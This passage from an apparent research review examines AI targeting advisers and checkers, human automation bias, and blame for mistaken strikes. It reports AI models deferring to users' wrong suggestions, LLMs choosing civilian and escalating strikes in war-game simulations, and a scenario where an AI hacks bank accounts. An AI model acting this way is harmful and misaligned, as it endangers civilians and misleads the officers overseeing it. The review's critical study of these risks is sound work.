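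The models also differed in how often they changed their answers. In a test where half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions that made a model less deferential to users also made it less responsive to credible sources. A checker that rarely changes its answer might not accept the staff's belief that the building is a workshop, but it might also reject a reliable report that a clinic has moved in.

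Most of the models tested gave almost as much weight to a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned as to the tool's own output. This suggests a risk for a targeting staff. If an officer types that the database confirms the target, the checker may treat this much like a database record, even if the officer has misremembered the result.

Controlling what the checker sees, and when, is probably more effective. A staff could have the checker examine the evidence and record a verdict, then show it the conclusions and reasoning of the analysts or the adviser and ask for a second verdict. Keeping both verdicts would preserve useful information from the staff, such as an informant's report, and show how often the staff's opinion changed the result. The instructions could also ask what the building is being used for, instead of stating that it is a workshop and asking whether the strike complies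 with the rules. These measures wouldn't help if the evidence is a file that the same staff wrote.

### Models that choose targets

An AI adviser could also recommend a target known to be civilian. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested for this in 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds of strike were on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

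All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, but at different rates:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about 67% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about 17% | 14.77 |

Each simulation had room for 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 used about 1.4% of the available slots for strikes on civilian targets. With only 30 simulations per model, the estimates are also imprecise. The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically clear margin only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

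Drinkall also gave each kind of civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks on similar targets. A bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one recommendation would miss such an increase.

Drinkall tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The region made no statistically detectable difference to how often models attacked civilian targets, but it did affect how often some models chose dual-use strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 chose them 1.8 times as often in the Middle East and 1.6 times as often in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA-3.1 chose them about 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe. With ten simulations per model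 in each region, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias in civilian targeting. It also didn't use real country names, so it didn't test whether models treat particular nationalities differently.

Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, since half of the options were strikes. The study did not compare the models with human players, who also do things in war games that they would never do in a war. The models also played governments that act on their own decisions, rather than advisers whose recommendations an officer can refuse.

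More importantly, the simulation tested whether models would choose a target clearly labelled as a hospital, not whether they could recognize one. In the workshop case, the adviser hasn't identified the building as a clinic, so a model that never chose the hospital in Drinkall's simulations could still nominate the clinic as a target.

All three models are now several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes a more recent study by Kenneth Payne, which put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through a simulated nuclear crisis. None of them chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and strategic nuclear attacks occurred. Escalation sped up when both sides' threats were credible, although deterrence theory predicts that credible threats prevent conflict.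 The study tested escalation, not the choice of civilian targets, so it can't show whether newer models do better on Drinkall's measures. But it gives some reason to doubt that general-purpose models automatically become more restrained as they improve.

### Air Force trials of AI-generated attack options

The US Air Force has tested AI advisers on a narrower job in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second trial, held near Las Vegas in July 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team built software to help operators match an aircraft and a weapon to an already identified target. Teams of people using the software then competed against teams working without it.

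According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But Robert Claude, a Space Force major general on the team that led the trials, said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. He expected that people would have to review the options for the foreseeable future.

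That review takes up much of the time the software saves. If an officer needs one minute to check each option, producing and checking the software's ten options takes about 10 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the human team's three. The software is then less than twice as fast as the team, down from 120 times as fast. Officers have an incentive to skip the checks, because skipping them keeps the full speed advantage. The published figures don't include the share of options that were invalid, so they can't show whether the software produced more usable options than the people did.

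A checker could help with errors like choosing the infrared weapon. The forecast comes from outside the adviser, so a fixed rule could use it to reject any weapon that doesn't work in the expected weather. Such a rule wouldn't help with a wrongly identified target, because the trial began after someone had chosen the target.

### From quizzes and invented wars to real targeting

The overlap between models' errors is more likely than some of these results to carry over to a targeting staff, because it seems fairly stable from one task to another. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on all four kinds of material tested, although the panel's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. Similar models would probably also make overlapping errors when reading intelligence reports. The result may not hold for systems that analyse images, because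 all four tests used text with a fixed set of answers.

These error rates are a poor guide to error rates on other material. Gorbett and colleagues found that the rates differed greatly between datasets, even with the same models. They also trained a classifier to find shared errors and tested it on material it hadn't seen. On the dataset of popular misconceptions, 40% of the claims it flagged were shared errors, compared with 36% of claims picked at random. For some pairs of models on other datasets, it did worse than chance. An army therefore can't put a 9% or 13% false agreement rate from a quiz into a risk assessment.

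Quizzes also don't test the effect of outdated files. A quiz question normally contains enough information to answer it, or asks about something the model could have learned in training. Real systems would probably share more errors than the quiz results suggest if they read the same outdated files, and fewer if the checker had its own recent images.

The experiments on deference have a different limitation. Shapira and colleagues mostly used the wrong answer that another model found most plausible, and Brown and colleagues always used a note that contradicted the judge's original verdict. These choices make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, where most of what people tell them is true. But a checker is there to catch plausible mistakes that the staff believe, so the results are more relevant to targeting than the artificial design might suggest. Military versions of the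 models may also have had further training on classified material, which could make them more or less deferential.

Armed forces could get better evidence by running the same experiments on their own records. They could collect old nominations where later investigation established what the building was, remove anything written after the strike, and give each file to the adviser and the checker. Running each file with and without the unit's opinion would measure deference, and comparing the two systems' mistakes would measure shared error. The results would probably still be too optimistic, because the records contain only the mistakes that somebody eventually discovered, and a mistake is less likely to be discovered if everyone who looked at the target made it.

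## Experiments on whether people correct AI targeting advice

If an AI adviser and an AI checker make the same mistake, only the approving officer is left to catch it. Many legal and ethical writers expect that officer to show automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often assert this without evidence, and that they overlook research suggesting algorithm aversion when the stakes are high. A few experiments have now tested how soldiers, cadets, students and members of the public respond to AI advice, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

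### Willingness to approve strikes

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky wrote with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting adviser and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged simulated strikes using target intelligence from either the AI adviser or human intelligence officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, especially when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

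This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust an AI adviser more than they trust a colleague, but weaker evidence that they check its recommendations. Suppose officers approve 80% of nominations from human analysts and 70% of identical nominations from an AI adviser. That difference is algorithm aversion, but the officers may have barely examined any of the nominations they approved.

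The effect of explanations is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. But the main outcome was willingness to approve a strike, and more approvals are an improvement only if the extra targets are genuine. In the workshop example, an explanation might truthfully list the rise in radio traffic, the old intelligence report and an aerial on the roof, and it could still persuade a hesitant officer to bomb the clinic. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to include nominations they knew to be wrong and see whether explanations led officers to approve fewer of those and more of the others.

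That outcome measure is the weakest point of the design. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study. A survey experiment described by the Modern War Institute had a similar result, with US officers doubting the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. But it recorded only what officers said about trust, and an officer who reports distrusting AI may still follow its advice when busy.

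Even strong aversion to AI advice might not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Officers who approve 80% of the human staff's targets authorise 80 strikes a year. Officers who distrust the AI system and approve only 40% of its targets reach the same number in four days.

### Giving up a correct judgement

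Researchers can measure whether people correct an AI system only if the task has a right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used aircraft identification to compare 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

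Kahn and colleagues counted errors in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9.0% of the rounds in which they received advice, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These figures include rounds with correct advice, which couldn't cause this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

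Both rates still understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because some participants had first given a wrong answer that the algorithm agreed with. In the practice rounds, the public was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and cadets were right 77% of the time. If their first answers in the main task were about as accurate, wrong advice led the public to abandon roughly 35% of its correct answers and cadets to abandon roughly 11% of theirs. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

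The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but it counts every round in which the algorithm was right and the participant didn't switch. About half of the advice was right, so participants kept their answer in about nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Most of them had probably given the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

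*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred to AI much more. The researchers ran two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people, mostly university students, and one with 423 people online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but nobody told participants that its advice was random.

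When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

These reversals include both correct and wrong first judgements, but the totals allow an estimate of how often people reversed correct ones. In the first experiment, about 72 of every 100 first judgements were right. After the robot disagreed, participants reversed about 58 and ended up with about 54 right. They must therefore have changed about 38 right answers to wrong and about 20 wrong answers to right, which means they reversed about 53% of their correct judgements. The same calculation gives 70% for the second experiment. This is probably a little high, because the overall reversal rate was only 67% and Holbrook and colleagues found that people reversed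 correct judgements less readily than wrong ones.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants rated their confidence in their first judgements at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those who changed their minds had been less sure than those who didn't. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them how they or the robot had done. A person in that position who believes the robot is competent should often follow it. The mistake was to assume the robot was competent without evidence, and an officer could make the same mistake with newly installed software.

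A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants reversed 65.1% of their judgements when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and 67.9% when an animated humanoid did. The experiments' main weakness is that they had no human adviser for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the deference was specific to AI. In the aircraft study, cadets changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an algorithm.

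### Mistakes that remain after the AI is gone

An armed force might, as a safeguard, have officers review some cases with the AI switched off. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common in a picture of tissue. For some participants, a simulated AI labelled the pictures as positive or negative. In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of 60 pictures correctly and the other ten incorrectly. Those ten all had the same 40-to-60 mix of colours. People working alone misjudged only about 6% of pictures with that mix.

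In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with AI advice misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten pictures, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second, with 199 people online, added a round in which nobody had AI advice. The group that had received advice misjudged 35% of the problem pictures while they had it and 18% after it was removed, compared with 5% in that later round for the group that never had it. The group that had received advice also leaned towards the AI's mistake on new pictures with equal numbers of both colours, which had no right answer.

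In the third experiment, with 197 people, one group started with AI advice and then worked alone. It misjudged 37% of the problem pictures with the advice and 33% without it, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The other group started alone and misjudged 7%, but its error rate also rose to 37% once the AI was switched on, so practising alone had given no detectable protection. Awareness of the AI's mistakes didn't solve the problem either, since about 81% of participants noticed them.

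For targeting, this matters most when a person has to catch an AI checker's errors. Suppose a checker never objects to strikes on clinics with radio aerials. An officer who works with it for months may come to treat an aerial as a sign of military use. If the unit then asks that officer to review old cases without seeing the checker's verdicts, the review will look independent, but the officer may repeat the checker's mistake. At the rates found in the second experiment, a reviewer who had never used the AI would miss about 5 of every 100 errors of the kind it typically makes, while one who had used it would miss about 18. In the formula for false agreement, working with the checker has raised the correlation between its errors and the reviewer's.

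It would therefore be sensible for people who have never worked with the checker to do some of the reviews. It might also help to show officers what past targets turned out to be, when that is known.

The experiments' main weakness is that participants had learned the rule for diagnosing the disease only minutes earlier, so some may have taken the AI's labels as further instruction. An experienced analyst who has seen hundreds of clinics should be harder to mislead. Vicente and Matute also call the AI's influence long-term, but they tested people straight after the AI phase, so the experiments don't show whether it would last a week.

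### AI knowledge, training and warnings

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets in the aircraft study scored almost twice as high as the public on questions about how AI works. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the results as good news about training. Horowitz told the outlet that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but said the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military.

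The study didn't test the effect of training, however, because it didn't assign some participants to an AI course and others to none. When Kahn and colleagues accounted for several explanations at once, being a cadet still predicted fewer errors, but knowledge of and experience with AI, trust in AI, and practice scores did not. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as their military training or how seriously they took the task. The weakest point of the design is the difference between the two surveys. The researchers surveyed the public in nine countries in 2022 and the cadets at one American academy in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

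A little knowledge of AI may even be harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study of 9,000 adults in which automation bias followed something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, where beginners are overconfident. If the same is true of officers, a short course that makes them comfortable with an AI adviser could leave them worse at judging it than before.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army with honest test reports. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so cadets who relied on it were trusting a claim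 that a supplier could exaggerate.

Warning people that an AI system makes mistakes is cheaper than training them. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gave this warning to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each officer watched 12 short videos in which a stranger appeared near friendly troops, and decided each time whether to shoot. Some videos carried correct or incorrect labels of the kind an AI system adds to objects on a screen.

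The labels made no statistically detectable difference. Trainees resisted the wrong ones but didn't seem to benefit from the right ones, even though they needed help. In one set of videos, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, which means they shot people who posed no threat. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have taught trainees to ignore the labels altogether, but they can't confirm this because every participant received the warning. They also suggest that people prefer to rely on their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

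### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things in different conditions:

| Study | Participants | When the AI advice came | What people could check it against | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | With the proposed strike | Details supplied about the target | Willingness to approve |
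| Kahn and colleagues | US cadets and young members of the public | After a first answer | Visible features of the aircraft | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | After a first answer | Their own memory | Reversals and accuracy |
| Vicente and Matute | Students and online volunteers | With the picture | The picture | Errors during and after AI use |
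| Dobos and colleagues | Australian trainee officers | During the video | The video | Correct decisions to shoot or not |

The same officer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. An officer may approve fewer target nominations from an AI adviser than from analysts, as in *Black Box Warfare*, and still defer to it when unsure, as in the drone simulations. The first result is about how much people trust AI compared with other people, and the second is about what they do when the AI contradicts them.

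Soldiers and cadets deferred less than civilians in these experiments, but differences between the tasks may explain some or all of that gap. Only Kahn and colleagues gave both groups the same task, and their two samples differed in country and year as well as in military training. It is too early to conclude that soldiers are resistant to automation bias.

Having a person commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is a popular safeguard. Participants did this in both the aircraft study and the drone simulations, yet they still gave up between about a tenth and about two-thirds of their correct judgements. A first judgement seems to help little if it rests on a faint memory. Advice shown alongside the evidence can also mislead people even when the evidence is clear, as happened with Vicente and Matute's pictures. None of these studies randomly varied the order of judgement and advice, so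 they can't show how much it matters. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the AI gives its advice, or providing the advice only on request.

Whether people could check the advice probably explains more. Participants relied on it most when they had only their memory of a brief flash. The Australian trainees, who could see the stranger for themselves, seemed to ignore it. The workshop is closer to the first situation, since the building looks the same from above whether it holds radios or patients. The aircraft study had rounds like this, with one of the three features completely hidden, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of their error rates because participants couldn't verify the answer. The low error rate among cadets therefore applies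 to cases where people can find the answer by looking carefully.

The findings on stakes are more consistent than they look, because both suggest some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice. In *Black Box Warfare*, higher expected civilian harm made people warier of the AI adviser. In the drone simulations, people were less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy. Officers might therefore accept a checker's warning about a clinic more readily than an adviser's recommendation to strike it, though neither study included a checker. This caution would also depend on officers knowing the stakes. If a harm estimate left out the clinic's patients, the strike would look less worrying than it should.

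Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The review also found that the most effective designs make people question the output and verify it independently. For the workshop, that would mean showing the date of the last good photograph and asking the officer to confirm what the building is used for now. A longer list of reasons to attack could increase approvals without prompting anyone to check the building's current use.

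Time pressure doesn't explain the differences between the studies. In the aircraft task, which had a limit of seven or ten seconds, cadets deferred fairly little. Participants in the drone simulations deferred more than half the time, although they could think for as long as they liked after the images disappeared. Time may still matter, because no study gave some people a few seconds and others several minutes to check the same advice.

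### Conditions that nobody has tested

The experiments with weapons were also short. Participants identified ten aircraft, judged 12 drone targets or watched 12 videos. By contrast, Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Intelligence officers in Gaza reportedly spent only seconds on some approvals, according to Fortune (2024). An officer who must review hundreds of nominations in a shift may be tired, bored and under pressure to keep up. Vicente and Matute saw errors increase between the first and second halves of the AI phase in their second and third experiments, after no more than 60 pictures. They suggest fatigue or growing trust as possible reasons, and both could increase much more over a full day.

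None of the studies gave people two AI systems that agreed about a target. An officer who would question a single AI adviser might give way when an AI checker seems to confirm its advice. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, people judging used-car prices followed advice more often when two assessments agreed. But an officer who knows that both systems relied on one old file might discount the checker. An experiment could test this by telling only some officers where the checker got its information.

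The experiments also didn't test a checker that stays silent. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't alert them. Their study tested only errors of commission. With an AI checker, errors of omission may be more dangerous, because an officer who sees no objection has no advice on the screen to question.

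Finally, AI mistakes were far more common in the experiments than they would be in a well-run staff. The algorithm in the aircraft study and the robot in the drone simulations were wrong about half the time, and Vicente and Matute's system was wrong on about a sixth to a quarter of the pictures. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, only 4 of the 935 that the checker left unflagged were civilian sites. An officer approving 100 unflagged nominations a day would come across a civilian site every two or three days on average. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officers could therefore miss a larger share of a good system's rare mistakes than participants missed in these experiments.

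## Experiments on who is held responsible

If an officer approves the strike on the workshop and then learns that it was a clinic, the officer may feel responsible or may think that the software really made the decision. Relatives, journalists and superiors may blame the officer, the supplier or the AI adviser. Whether the officer deserves blame is a separate question that depends on what the officer knew and could have changed. A conscientious officer can feel terrible about a mistake that nobody could have caught, and a careless officer can feel no guilt and escape blame.

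Questionnaires can measure how responsible people feel and whom they blame, but they can't show who deserves the blame. Experiments can help a little by controlling the facts. Researchers can make a failure unavoidable, or give two machines the same error rate, and then check whether feelings of responsibility and blame match what the people and machines did.

### Overseers with fewer options

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights, each with a problem such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. A safe action was always available until the last flight, in which every action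 led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were for the crash.

Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six, who felt about equally responsible. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but a common conversion of its test statistics suggests that the number of options explained about 36% of the variation in felt responsibility, a large effect, and about 21% of the variation in whether participants thought they had caused the crash or could have prevented it. Ratings of the AI system changed only slightly and ratings of the developer did not detectably change, so participants did not clearly shift responsibility to either.

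Faas and colleagues describe a dilemma in which restricting what an overseer can do may make the system safer but may also undermine genuine moral responsibility, which is one of the reasons for having a human overseer. Their results make the dilemma look worse, because decisions improved only in the group with a single option. Cutting six options to two didn't reduce felt responsibility, but it didn't detectably improve accuracy either.

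They conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as the overseer keeps a meaningful choice, and they warn against adding fake choices to make people feel responsible. The last flight suggests that fake choices might do this quite well, because participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one, even though nobody could have prevented the crash. Similarly, a commander who could choose between a small bomb and a large one would probably feel responsible for hitting the clinic, although both would have hit it.

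The result may have another explanation. The single option was always safe in the first nine flights, so participants given only that option had seen few crashes before the last one. The other groups had made more mistakes and may have had those in mind when they rated their responsibility. The main question is also ambiguous, because someone who agrees that "I was responsible for the crash" may mean only that they caused it. Participants also answered separate questions about how much they were to blame and should be punished, but the paper doesn't report their answers.

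The effect may be weaker for a planned strike. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. An officer who sees only one recommended strike on the workshop can refuse it, because the building will still be there the next day. The experiment is closer to the decision of a crew facing an incoming missile, where refusing to act may be fatal.

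### Correcting the wrong adviser

When several AI systems are involved, people also have to work out which one caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this at Georgia Tech using a naval war game. They analysed six games from each of 26 players, who divided five aircraft between attacking an enemy carrier and defending their own. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on the attack, and another recommended how many to keep for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score only at the end.

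The scores depended mainly on when players launched their defenders. Sending them late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser tended to send several as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players often kept their approach to defence and delayed their attack instead, which affected the score less. They made fewer such changes after a good game, and tended to become more cautious overall after heavy losses. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced responsibility, in which players corrected the part of the plan that had done less harm.

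This is indirect evidence about blame, because the analysis relies on what players did next and not on whom they held responsible. A player who holds back attack aircraft after a loss may want a reserve without blaming the attack adviser. The best strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games, and 26 players is a small sample.

Still, a targeting staff could easily make a similar mistake. It might learn about the clinic weeks after the strike, when the most memorable part is the video of the final approach. It could then tighten the AI supervisor's rules for aborting an attack, but leave the three-year-old file and the adviser's ranking method unchanged. A record of what each system contributed would help if somebody reads it before deciding what to fix.

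### How observers assign blame

An AI system's appearance may also affect how much people blame it. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) asked 32 people, 31 of whom finished, to guide simulated aircraft past enemy fire with an AI teammate. The teammate was pictured as either human or mechanical, with one, two or three stars to show its rank, while participants had two. All the teammates had the same error rates, so the quality of their advice gave no reason to blame one more than another.

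On a seven-point scale, participants blamed one-star human-like teammates 0.62 points less than three-star ones, and 0.92 points less on hard missions. Rank did not significantly affect blame for mechanical-looking teammates. Participants' odds of accepting a recommendation were about 1.6 times as high for one-star teammates as for three-star ones, and about a third lower for mechanical-looking teammates than for human-like ones.

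If this holds up, a supplier could make an AI adviser both more persuasive and less likely to be blamed by giving it a friendly face and a junior rank. But the evidence about rank is weak. Participants did not see three-star teammates as more leader-like than one-star ones, and the human-like pictures also differed in hair and eye colour. Gall and Stanton conclude that participants took more of the blame themselves when they had a low-ranking, human-like teammate. However, both of their questions were only about the teammate's blame, and participants who blamed it less may have blamed bad luck or the difficulty of the mission rather than themselves.

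In other experiments, observers judge a story. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) ran two surveys of 200 people each about cases in which an adviser helps decide on bail. Respondents assigned as much blame and liability to AI advisers as to human ones, but were less inclined to say that an AI adviser had a duty to do the job properly. In a story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts. The AI's average blame rating was 78, compared with 45 for the user. Observers would probably blame a targeting officer more than that user, who never approved the hacking.

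*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) cites several experiments suggesting that people do not find it strange to blame a machine, although philosophers often assume they do. Kneer and Christen see two opposite dangers. People who want somebody punished for a death may blame a commander or programmer who took every reasonable precaution, or they may blame the machine and let off a person who was at fault. Manufacturers and armed forces could exploit the tendency to blame machines by describing a strike as the software's error. In Kneer and Christen's own survey of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, respondents judged the bombing of surrendering soldiers about equally wrong whether a human or an AI system had flown the aircraft.

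#### Blame for military strikes

In survey experiments on the American public, people blamed a drone operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the machine had more autonomy. That suggests people would blame an officer who approves an AI adviser's recommendation more than one who switches on an autonomous weapon. The experiments don't show how much people would blame the approving officer, or whether they would blame that officer less if an AI checker had also failed to object.

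Gall and Stanton describe a 2019 experiment by Malle and colleagues in which participants read about a drone strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an artificial agent about equally for either decision. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command and are less inclined to see a machine that way. If superiors think similarly, an officer who cancels a strike because of an AI checker's warning risks being blamed for trusting a machine if the building turns out to be a workshop after all and the militia keeps its radios.

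Larger surveys mostly don't measure who people hold responsible. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. Support doesn't show whom people would blame, since someone can support an AI adviser and still want its users to go to prison for a bad strike. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at US war colleges about trust in AI. Researchers could learn more about blame by giving soldiers and the public the same account of the clinic strike, varying whether the checker objected, stayed silent or didn't exist, and asking them to divide the blame among the officer, the headquarters and the supplier.

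### How trainee officers explain their decisions

An inquiry into a strike will probably ask the officer whether the software influenced the decision. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues for the Australian Army Research Centre, gives some reason to be careful with the answer. It is a fuller account of the experiment in which 81 trainee officers decided whether to shoot a stranger shown on video, and AI labels had no statistically detectable effect. After each video, the trainees said whether the labels had affected their decision.

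Many trainees thought the labels had affected their decisions. When the footage was blurred and the label was wrong, 45% said the label had affected their decision negatively and 22% said positively. The researchers suspect that trainees approved of labels that matched what they already believed, right or wrong. Some may have meant only that a label distracted them. Even so, an officer who tells an inquiry that the AI system was misleading could be sincere but wrong about what caused the mistake.

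The trainees were also very confident, even when their decisions were wrong. Many wrote that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing an error, and that they looked at body language and movement because they thought software would struggle to interpret these cues. They stressed the need for human oversight. These answers suggest they saw the decision as their own, although nobody asked them directly how responsible they felt.

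Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also discuss "moral buffering", a tendency to defer to a machine because doing so reduces guilt if things go wrong, but their experiment did not test for it. They recommend that future studies raise the stakes and look at whether people then rely on AI more or shift blame onto it. Participants in their experiment may have had little reason to do either, because they had about 20 seconds to watch a video of a single stranger and knew that nobody would get hurt.

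### Feeling less responsible while remaining liable

Under the law of war, an officer's responsibility depends on what the officer knew and did, and on whether the officer took feasible precautions. Feeling like a spectator is not an excuse. If AI support makes officers feel less responsible without changing their legal duties, they may take less care over decisions they will later have to answer for.

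The loss of care is plausible but not certain. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research in which splitting a task along a chain of command spread responsibility and may have made people less reluctant to harm others. An AI adviser and an AI checker add two more links to the chain. In the delivery drone experiment, participants with one option decided faster, but they also had less to compare, so their speed doesn't prove that they cared less.

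Legal liability also doesn't deter carelessness unless officers think about it before they approve a strike. An officer who regards the approval as a formality may not see it as a personal decision until an investigator reads out the log. Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility begins and ends. That would reduce the surprise, but if an officer has no time to look at the evidence and no way to get more, a warning can't make the blame fair and may make the officer feel guiltier.

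That guilt can do lasting damage. Operators in a moral crumple zone carry the blame for the failure of a whole system, and *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) argues that they can suffer moral injury, a deep distress over having taken part in something wrong. The paper's example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The military punished some of the personnel involved, but according to the paper, nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems of people and technology that led to the attack.

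A better remedy is to assign liability according to how much control each party had. A headquarters that gives officers one option and 20 seconds to approve it would then be liable for much of the outcome.

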